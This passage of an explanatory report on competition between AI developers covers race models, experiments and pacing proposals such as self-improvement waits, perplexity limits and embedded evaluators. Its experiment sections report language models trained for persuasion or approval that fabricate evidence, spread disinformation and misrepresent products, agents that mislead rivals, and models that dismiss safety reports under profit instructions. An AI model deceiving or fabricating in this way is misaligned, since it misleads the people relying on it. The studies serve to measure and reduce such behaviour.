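A firm can also slow its rivals by convincingly committing to go slower and spend more on safety. The rivals then have less reason to rush, and all the firms may be better off. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is visible and expensive, but a rival might still doubt the company's commitment because it withdrew its earlier promise to pause. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies may also support industry-wide rules, because common limits relieve the pressure on each of them to cut safety work.

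A government could enter the race with a project that puts safety before speed. An extra competitor normally makes the race more dangerous, but a cautious one could give the world a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. The project would lose this advantage if the government started to prioritize winning. Like the other remedies, a public project helps only in some circumstances.

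### When two rivals are the worst number

A year earlier, one of the same economists, Polborn (2025), found in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that more competitors could make firms more careful. In the model, each firm chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology. A less restricted system competes better but is more likely to cross an unknown threshold and cause a catastrophe. That risk depends only on the least restricted system in the industry.

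A firm that is more careful than its most reckless rival therefore gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. In every equilibrium where firms don't choose at random, they all adopt equally loose restrictions, and the maximum strictness depends only on the firm that values winning most. Anthropic made much the same argument when it dropped its pledge to pause.

When all the firms are equally reckless, a firm that goes further raises the risk for everyone, including itself, whether or not it wins. What it gains is a better chance of the prize. That improvement shrinks as the field grows, because a slightly stronger system is less likely to change who wins among ten firms than between two. With $N$ firms, the pressure to loosen restrictions is proportional to

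$$\frac{(N-1)\,\pi}{N(N+\pi)},$$

where $\pi$ is the value of winning to the most reckless firm, measured against a catastrophe that costs it 1. If $\pi$ is 0.5, the pressure is 0.10 for two firms and about 0.07 for five. If $\pi$ is 10, it is higher for five firms than for two. Two is the worst number whenever winning is worth less to every firm than avoiding the catastrophe.

Armstrong and his coauthors assume that one system wins and that only its safety matters. Polborn's assumption fits better if several developers deploy models at once and any of them could cause a catastrophe. Current AI partly fits both assumptions, since many models are on sale at the same time but companies also talk of reaching a decisive system first. Economists therefore have to decide whose mistakes would harm everyone before they can say whether another competitor would make AI safer.

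Polborn also shows that firms gain more from removing restrictions when a small advantage is more likely to decide the contest. A firm with a 10% stronger system would gain little by removing restrictions if it won about 52% of contests against one rival, but a lot if it won 87%. When the stronger system is nearly certain to win, all the firms remove every restriction, even if they care far more about avoiding the catastrophe than about winning the prize.

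### Deploying first or learning from a rival

A developer with a finished model faces a simpler choice, whether to release it now or test it first. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model this choice with two firms and two periods. Each firm can deploy in the first period, or test its model and decide in the second whether to deploy. A safe model earns 1 per period if its owner is alone in the market, and the firms share the market if both deploy. An unsafe model costs its owner $L$ in liability, also divided by market share if both deploy, and the owner then withdraws it. If a firm deploys a safe model first and its rival joins later, the first firm keeps a share $k$ of the market, which is more than half.

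If an untested model would make money on average in its first period, both firms deploy at once, and they would do so even if they could coordinate. The interesting case is when it would lose money. Let $\lambda$ be the chance that a model is unsafe, so that the expected loss is $E = \lambda L - (1-\lambda)$. With perfect tests, two firms that coordinated would always wait. Separately, each also considers the gain from being first,

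$$G = \delta(1-\lambda)(1-\lambda+\rho\lambda)\left(k-\tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the weight of the second period relative to the first and $\rho$ measures how closely the safety of one model matches that of the other. The outcome depends on how $G$ compares with $E$:

- If $G$ is larger than $E$, both firms deploy early whatever they expect the other to do.
- If $G$ is between half of $E$ and $E$, each deploys early only if it expects the other to, so both may wait or both may rush. Choi and colleagues attribute the rush to fear of missing out.
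- If $G$ is less than half of $E$, both wait.

Suppose each model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, liability is 4.5, both periods count equally, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the first mover keeps 70% of the market. Then $E$ is 0.1 and $G$ is 0.144, so both firms deploy early. Their expected profits over the two periods are as follows:

| A firm's own choice | If the rival waits | If the rival deploys early |
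|---|---|---|
| Test and wait | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Deploy early | 0.48 | 0.39 |

Each firm does better by deploying early, whatever the other does, but when both deploy early they get 0.39 each instead of the 0.44 they would get if both waited. If the first mover kept only 60% of the market, each firm might still deploy early for fear that the other would. At 55%, both would wait.

Greater similarity between the models also encourages firms to rush. If one model is safe, the other probably is too, so each firm expects to face its rival in the second period and wants the larger share. This concern applies in practice because AI developers often build on similar methods.

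Similarity between models can have the opposite effect when tests are unreliable, because a firm can then learn more by letting its rival deploy first and watching what happens. Suppose the two models are either both safe or both unsafe, the chance that they are unsafe is 26%, tests catch 75% of unsafe models, and the first mover keeps 60% of the market. A firm that deploys first alone expects to earn 0.01, while the firm that waits expects 0.30. Both therefore prefer to wait, so neither deploys early, and together they earn 0.23 instead of the 0.31 they would have earned if at least one had.

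As the danger rises, firms go from rushing to hesitating more than is best for their profits. At still higher levels of risk, they would wait even if they coordinated. If a catastrophe would harm the public badly, society usually does best when both firms wait, so hesitation that costs shareholders money may be good for everyone else.

Making firms pay for harm helps prevent rushed releases, but it is not always enough. Choi and colleagues calculate that a single firm would release at the socially best time if its liability equaled the total harm divided by $1+C$, where $C$ is what consumers gain for each unit of profit. For example, if the harm is 30 and consumers gain 2 per unit of profit, liability should be 10. Two rivals facing that liability could still release too early, since each would also want the first mover's share of the market.

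The rush depends mainly on whether the first mover keeps its customers. Choi and colleagues give several reasons why it might. Users' questions and corrections give it data to improve its model, it can use its best model to build the next, and customers find it hard to leave an assistant that has learned their habits. The evidence from AI markets is mixed. Most firms on OpenRouter mainly use one model, but leads at the frontier don't last long.

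Firms can learn by waiting only if they can see what happened to their rivals. Google disclosed its incident during Irregular's tests about seven weeks after Anthropic disclosed its own, so a developer relying on public information would have learned slowly. It also matters whether a firm can withdraw an unsafe model, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. If the harm can't be undone, a firm gains much less from deploying a model to find out whether it is safe, although a rival may still learn from the disaster.

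### If there is no finish line

Many of these results depend on a prize for arriving first. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that no such prize exists. They write mainly about the United States and China, but much of their argument applies to companies. The space race had a clear end when astronauts landed on the Moon, whereas AI developers can keep improving their systems indefinitely, so being ahead at any one time wins nothing permanent.

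A leading company's advances also spread to its followers. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. It kept its methods largely secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Followers can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic says three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

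If a rival can copy most of an advance within months, a company gains less by cutting tests to be first. In Choi and colleagues' model, this would reduce $k$ toward one half and make waiting more attractive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related argument that the gains from winning may be smaller than supporters of a race suppose, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If both points are right, racing may not serve even a country's or company's own interests.

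Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, which require enormous investment and know-how that is hard to copy. Frontier AI also requires a great deal of money and hardware. A system that could improve itself might extend its lead before others caught up. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because returns usually diminish and shortages of chips and electricity would slow the leader, but they concede that exponential self-improvement would be an exception.

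Askell and colleagues describe a perpetual race, which has no final prize but in which a company can earn more for as long as it is ahead. Without a final prize, developers have less reason to take extreme risks, but they still have an incentive to release models before their competitors do, especially when the gap between them is small. A company with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

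*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms. Each firm develops its technology for as long as it likes and earns more when its technology is better than its rival's. Further development risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The more advanced firm determines the risk, which disappears once both firms have stopped developing.

Each firm compares the extra profit from continuing with the added danger. Suppose another month of work would raise all its future profits by 2% if its rival made no progress. If that month carried a 1% chance of disaster, the firm would continue. At 3% it would prefer to stop, as long as its rival stopped too. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the added danger starts to outweigh the extra profit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and will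 have no reason to continue alone.

When firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, each wants the other to stop first. If detection is slow enough, both may keep going until disaster becomes certain. If it is fast enough, and a further condition on profits holds, they always stop eventually, but they pass the safer stopping point by roughly the time it takes to notice a stop. In a version where a rival might be the kind of firm that never stops, Fudenberg and Koh find that even two reasonable firms race to disaster if they are suspicious enough of each other. Faster detection usually helps a firm show that it has stopped, but at moderate levels of trust it can also lead each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped first.

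Amodei and Hassabis both said in January 2026 that they would favor a pause if every competitor joined it. Even if they meant it, a delay in learning that a rival had stopped could make such a pause difficult. Anthropic had already paused its riskier training for several weeks when it announced the pause in August, so a rival relying on public statements could not have responded at the start. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a firm that stops can never restart, but real companies can, as OpenAI did within two weeks in September. A rival would therefore need to know both that a company had stopped and how long it would stay stopped.

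## What experiments show about competition and safety

Economic models predict what firms would do if each calculated its best choice. Experiments can test what people and AI models do when the less careful choice brings a larger reward. Two recent studies partly address this question, although neither observed a company. In one, pairs of people competed in a small race, choosing between safe and unsafe development. In the other, researchers trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users.

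### A race for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each participant played a company racing one competitor. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps.

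Unsafe development also paid more. Players earned units worth 2 pence each. If both chose Safe, each got 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From round five on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. At the end, the player with the most steps won 100 units (£2), and tied players split the prize.

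Choosing Unsafe exposed the winner to a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. For a player who chose Unsafe in $n_U$ of $T$ rounds, the chance of a setback was

$$q = p_{\max} \times \frac{n_U}{T},$$

where the maximum risk $p_{\max}$ was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Tied players both faced this risk, but a player who lost the race did not.

Suppose that Ada and Ben play with a maximum risk of 60%, and that their race ends after five rounds:

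| Round | Ada | Ben | Ada earns | Ben earns | Ada's lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Ada finishes on 6.5 steps and Ben on 6, so she adds the 100-unit prize to the 8.4 units she had already earned. She chose Unsafe in three of five rounds, which gives her a 36% chance of losing everything and expected earnings of 69.4 units (£1.39). Ben keeps his 6.6 units, or 13 pence. If he had chosen Unsafe in round five as well, the two would have tied, and his expected earnings would have been 37.1 units, even with a 36% chance of losing everything.

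Half a step can therefore be worth a lot. Two players who always chose Safe for five rounds would earn 55 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would expect to earn 93.6 units with a maximum risk of 60%, or 87.2 with a maximum of 90%. Even the highest maximum risk does little to discourage the first Unsafe move, because the risk builds up gradually.

### What the players did

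The data supported neither of the researchers' two main preregistered hypotheses. The first was that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about equally often in both conditions, 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. The second was that people's attitudes to risk would predict their choices. To measure these attitudes, the researchers asked each participant to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The gamble people picked did not predict their choices in the race.

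The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how people behaved in the first two. Its members chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. One figure caption reverses the difference between the groups, but the averages are clear. A simple comparison with either of the other groups just reaches statistical significance, but the effect is not significant in the regressions. The groups also differed in other ways. The 10% group played months after the others, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

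The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their hypotheses failed. Such findings need more caution, because anyone who looks for enough patterns in a data set will find some that arose by chance. The analyses cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from round two on.

The clearest pattern is that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. The two fullest versions of the analysis put the coefficient at 0.640 and 0.607, depending on whether they account for the participant's own first move. These coefficients convert to odds, the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe:

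$$e^{0.640} \approx 1.90, \qquad e^{0.607} \approx 1.83.$$

Players' odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high when their opponent had chosen Unsafe. A player who would otherwise have had an even chance of doing so would have a chance of about 65%. These figures apply to players who had just chosen Safe and were roughly level in the race.

The link is weaker in the type of analysis the researchers registered in advance, which allows each pair its own usual level of Unsafe play. In that analysis, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.3, and the result narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs, although early imitation could itself have created those differences. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading the link as causal, since each move depends on everything both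 players have done before.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title that falling behind causes unsafe development. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This effect is significant in the version of the analysis that accounts for the participant's first move (p = 0.048) but not in the one that leaves it out (p = 0.113). It also seems to depend on the player's own previous move. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with players who were ahead choosing Unsafe slightly more often.

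One possible reason is that players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so many leaders are inclined to choose it anyway. That could hide any tendency for a lead to make people more careful. Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round were somewhat more likely to choose it later, though this result too is only marginally significant in the fuller versions.

### Four strategies

To explain these patterns, the researchers built a model of a population in which players copy strategies that earn more and occasionally switch at random. It has four strategies:

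- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the opponent's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the opponent's last move.

The table compares participants' choices with the model's results when its players strongly favor higher-earning strategies. The expected earnings are for an average race of nine rounds.

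| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices by participants | Units each if both always choose Safe | Units each if both always choose Unsafe | Leading strategy in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61.2 | Always Unsafe |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27.2 | Conditionally Antisocial Safe |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 6.8 | Conditionally Safe |

The Always Safe strategy never lasts in the model, because an opponent who chooses Unsafe once and Safe thereafter finishes half a step ahead and wins with almost no risk. Earlier models of AI races often left out players who start aggressively and then respond to their opponent. The new model shows how such players can do well.

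Conditionally Safe leads at 90% because it avoids the setback by finishing second. Against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, it chooses Safe once, then copies Unsafe and stays half a step behind. It loses the prize but keeps about 16.6 units over nine rounds, while two players who always choose Unsafe expect only 6.8 each. This may not apply to AI companies, because finishing second would not protect a company if the winner's system caused a disaster that harmed everyone.

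The model also fits participants' choices best when it contains a lot of randomness. At the best-fitting setting, a player who sees another strategy earn 50 units more adopts it only 62% of the time. Since the researchers built the model after seeing the data, its fit is not an independent test. The model shows how reciprocal Unsafe play could persist, but not which strategy any participant was using.

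### Language models that compete for approval

In the race experiment, the researchers labeled one choice Unsafe. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead looked for bad behavior that nobody had asked for. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

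For each item, a model wrote two versions. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 audience members with short biographies, choosing between the two versions as each one. El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate only the version that most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions.

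The researchers then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task. They used GPT-4o to check each text for misbehavior. For disinformation, it checked whether the text contained numbers that were not in the source, a test that counts harmless guesses as well as serious lies. In one example, a source article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote that it had killed 80. For sales, GPT-4o judged whether the pitch might amount to an unfair or deceptive practice, such as describing a silicone case when the product description never mentioned silicone. People checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 88.

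The results below are for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that training made no difference.

| Task and model | Trained model's win rate | What GPT-4o looked for | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
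| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the speeches also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behavior in social media posts rose slightly for both models. Llama's disinformation on social media was the only measure that fell, and it fell under both training methods.

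The paper's summary makes the results sound more dramatic. It reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% rise is about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks the trained and untrained models had identical rates, so this rise could easily be noise.

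Deception can't explain most of the gains either. Even if every additional misleading pitch from Llama had turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would account for only about 0.3 of the 5.9 percentage points its win rate gained. By the same reasoning, deception accounts for at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points gained by Qwen's social media posts. The models seem to have won mainly by writing more appealing text, and some also became less accurate.

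El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Text feedback raised win rates by more on average than before. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. How much misbehavior accompanies higher win rates therefore depends on the audience.

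The researchers also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). This is good evidence that the simulated customers predicted which pitches would appeal to real ones. However, the participants did not spend their own money or receive the product, whereas a real customer who ordered a silicone case and got a plastic one could return it and leave a bad review.

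### Later experiments without a rival

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of *Moloch's Bargain*. The closest study is *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's central criminal court. Each model tried to persuade another model, acting as a juror, to convict. The prosecutors were allowed to use only a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify invented claims more reliably.

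Training rewarded models playing a prosecutor for changing a juror's mind. When the juror began with a 10% belief in conviction, the models raised that belief by 37 to 49 percentage points before training and by 86 points after. But fabricated claims also increased, from about one per case to more than six. The models also fabricated more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

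These models misbehaved without a rival, so competition isn't necessary for this kind of misbehavior. Rewarding a model only for changing someone's mind can be enough. Competition may still matter in practice if it gives companies a reason to train models that way. The models often failed to recognize their own fabrications as false, and training made them worse at recognizing them, so many of the fabrications seem to have been mistakes rather than deliberate lies.

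Wei and colleagues also measured how penalizing dishonest and coercive tactics affected the models' persuasiveness. With the penalty, the models used these tactics less than half as often, but training improved their persuasiveness by only 26 to 27%. Without it, training improved persuasiveness by roughly 75% for the smaller model and 130% for the larger, from slightly different starting points. If two companies sold such systems, the one that left out the penalty might have the more persuasive product. First training the models on honest examples from a stronger model made the tradeoff less severe.

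An instruction can have a similar effect without any training. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) asked eight models to review ambiguous safety reports at a fictional manufacturer. When told that their main objective was to maximize profit, the models recommended informing the board 60.5% of the time, down from 74.4%, and the share of judgments that dismissed the risk rose by 6.8 percentage points. But three of the models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, hardly changed their judgments, so developers may be able to train models to resist this pressure. Vaguer instructions, such as to use sound business judgment, had about the same effect as the profit instruction, which suggests that the models were reacting to business language in general.

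Two other studies did make AI agents compete. In the simulated market of *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents were more likely to send a misleading message after receiving one, much as people in the race tended to choose Unsafe after an opponent did. The agents also misled others more when their stock was low, but less as the simulation went on. More capable models were no more likely to mislead others.

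In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that bid against each other lied more often when they were allowed to deceive, but this did not reliably help them win. In one comparison, the strongest agents that did not use extended reasoning won 80% of the time when their instructions did not mention deception and 66% when the instructions allowed it. A company that expects to gain by being less honest may therefore be wrong, at least if its customers respond like the simulated ones in this experiment.

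### From a game to a company

The race experiment is most informative about how individuals respond to a visible opponent. Each participant could see the other's last move, earnings, risk and progress, while AI companies often learn of a rival's testing decisions late or not at all. The stakes were also tiny, and people may risk £2 more freely than a company would risk its reputation. However, executives spending investors' money might take risks that the participants would have avoided.

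Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show how much competition increased Unsafe play. Some people may have chosen Unsafe simply because it paid 1.4 units more per round whatever the opponent did. A better test would include a group that played alone for the same money, with a prize for reaching a target number of steps. If people chose Unsafe much less often in that group, competition would be the likely reason.

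*Moloch's Bargain* has a similar gap, because it doesn't compare models trained to beat a rival with models trained to please an audience without one. Its models were also far smaller than those at the frontier. Developers of larger models can add safety training, check a model's outputs before customers see them, and refuse to let customers train a model for some purposes. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job, but it allowed the sales and social media tasks.

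Neither study included a safety team that could lose its chips or a release date that a rival could bring forward. They make it more plausible that people imitate a rival's risks and that rewarding success alone can make a model less honest, but can't show that either has happened at a particular developer. The race would be more realistic if a setback harmed both players, as a serious AI accident might. Fernández Domingos and Han also suggest adding monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown to see whether any of these stops one player's Unsafe move from leading to another's.

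## Rules meant to bind every competitor: pacing, evaluators and law

A law or an industry agreement can require caution from every developer at once, so that none of them loses by being careful. In the earlier example, Quick earned 750 per cycle and Careful 450 because only Careful tested its models for three weeks. If both had to test for three weeks, they would release on the same day again and earn 600 each. Careful would test as much as before without losing sales to Quick. The downside would fall on customers, who would get Quick's models three weeks later.

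A rule meant to bind every competitor needs a limit that outsiders can measure, someone to check that companies stay within it, and a consequence for those that don't. If the companies agree on the limit among themselves, they also need permission under competition law.

The consequence has to be larger when checking is weak. Quick would gain 150 per cycle by secretly skipping the test. If inspectors catch a breach with probability $p$ and impose a fine $F$, the fine deters Quick only if

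$$pF > 150.$$

A fine of just over 300 is enough if inspectors catch half of all breaches. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to exceed 1,500, which is two and a half cycles' normal income.

### From an employees' letter to five principles

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter calling on governments to "pace" frontier AI development. It made sense to address governments because an employee who thinks the industry is moving too fast can do little alone, and even a sympathetic employer cannot slow its rivals.

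In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that frontier companies admit outside evaluators, that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that those governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators. Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, but according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and also promised to admit evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right".

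By November Amodei wanted legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe his five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a new frontier model when it starts training it and when it starts using it internally, as well as at release. It would also have to report serious incidents.
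- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access close to an employee's.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to build the next one.
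- **Pacing.** Regulators could stop the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safety and security.

The main difference from a rule about release is that regulators could act earlier. A law that applied only when a company put a model on sale would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the Hugging Face attack.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so a fixed compute limit would permit more capable models each year. But capability is harder to measure than chips. He gives no threshold values in his essay and leaves them to a qualified agency such as CAISI.

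### How the speed limit would work

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei thinks no company should attempt the full version, in which a model would build its successor without human involvement. He proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During the wait, people could study the new model, and the company could use it for safety work but not to advance the next frontier model. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a trial of the same idea.

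The wait limits how often improvements can build on each other. The table shows the most that could happen in a year if each generation made research 20% faster than the one before and took no time to build.

| Wait between generations | Generations in a year | Speed of research at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | About 114 times |
| 60 days | 6 | About 3 times |
| 90 days | 4 | About 2 times |

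Building a frontier model still takes weeks or months, so nobody is close to producing 26 generations a year. The wait would take up most of the cycle only if AI shortened every other step.

The wait would apply only to a much more capable model, so a company might avoid it by making smaller improvements. Ten models, each 2% better than the last, would add up to a gain of 22%. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had gone through the wait. Someone would also have to decide what counts as safety work, since a company could continue much of its research under that label.

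### Moving resources once a risk appears

Companies could keep using their chips during a slowdown. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, sets out a plan from the Institute for Progress, a policy research group. Government would first specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company exceeded one, policy would encourage it to move resources from its riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

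Suppose a company uses 50 units of compute for capability research, 40 to serve customers and 10 for safety. After it crosses a threshold, it moves 20 units out of capability research and splits them equally between safety and customers. Capability research slows down, but the safety team has twice as much compute. The 10 extra units for customers start earning money immediately if demand exceeds supply, as Anthropic says it does. This makes the plan cheaper than a pause of the same length.

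Companies can also move staff to safety work. Mynavi News reports that by November Anthropic had transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, many from the teams that train its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It did this voluntarily, so its rivals' research teams stayed as large as before.

A threshold would also bind the leading company first. A rival just below the threshold could keep going and catch up. This is harmless if the rival then faces the same rule, but it could penalize a cautious leader if the rival is in a country without such a rule. Fist and colleagues want policies that don't systematically disadvantage cautious companies or countries, and they recommend developing technology that could verify agreements between parties who distrust each other.

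They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. They think there is evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but it is less clear how much such automation would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They therefore recommend preparing now and deciding on pacing later. For example, they propose that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research and to report incidents, and that companies voluntarily publish more about the underlying science.

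### Perplexity as a shared measure

Late in 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that developers could use to set common limits. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends tracking how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Developers already do this internally by giving the model text that it has not seen in training. For each token, they note the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If there are $N$ tokens and these probabilities are $p_1$ to $p_N$, then

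$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i.$$

Suppose a model gives the right tokens in a three-token sequence probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The log-perplexity is about 0.77, and the perplexity is $e^{0.77}$, or about 2.2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Lower scores mean better predictions.

OpenAI published scores measured on its internal code. The typical probabilities below are geometric means, calculated assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

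| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Major new results in mathematics |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to pass a certain perplexity score until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. One milestone might be a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He did not choose a first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

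The measure is practical because a developer can check it throughout pretraining and stop at the limit, before anyone uses the model. It also accounts for better methods, not just more chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that a METR employee made this point in a personal capacity.

But the scores miss much of the gain in capability. Thezvi notes that they barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models became far more capable. Most of the improvement came from training after pretraining and from teaching models to reason at length. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of it. A company that reached such a limit could stop pretraining and use its chips for reinforcement learning instead.

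Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 240. If one divides the file into 300 tokens and the other into 250, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.96. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this. Developers would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on, and OpenAI can hardly give its internal code to rivals. An outside evaluator could keep a secret text and run the test at each company.

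Pachocki acknowledges most of these weaknesses and adds that nobody knows how low the score can go. Near that floor, a small improvement might bring a large gain in ability, so a limit would need to be more precise when the risks were greatest. Other developers' scores are not available, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI gave its competitors useful information by publishing first, which suggests it takes the idea seriously, but a limit would require their scores too.

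### Evaluators inside the companies

Any of these limits would need someone to check what companies do before release. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. Amodei wants them to verify that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

The precedent for placing evaluators inside AI companies is banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider. Anthropic uses this comparison but admits it is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. American bank examiners work for the government and can demand records, and their agencies can order a bank to change its conduct. They normally keep their findings confidential.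 AI evaluators have no such powers and enter only by invitation, so their influence comes mainly from what they can publish.

Publication therefore became the main dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions, though it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full reports and only removed confidential information.

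OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of an earlier report, the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and removed non-public information before publication, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*. The researchers said the edits did not change their main conclusions, but readers cannot check that without seeing the original.

#### What Anthropic allowed

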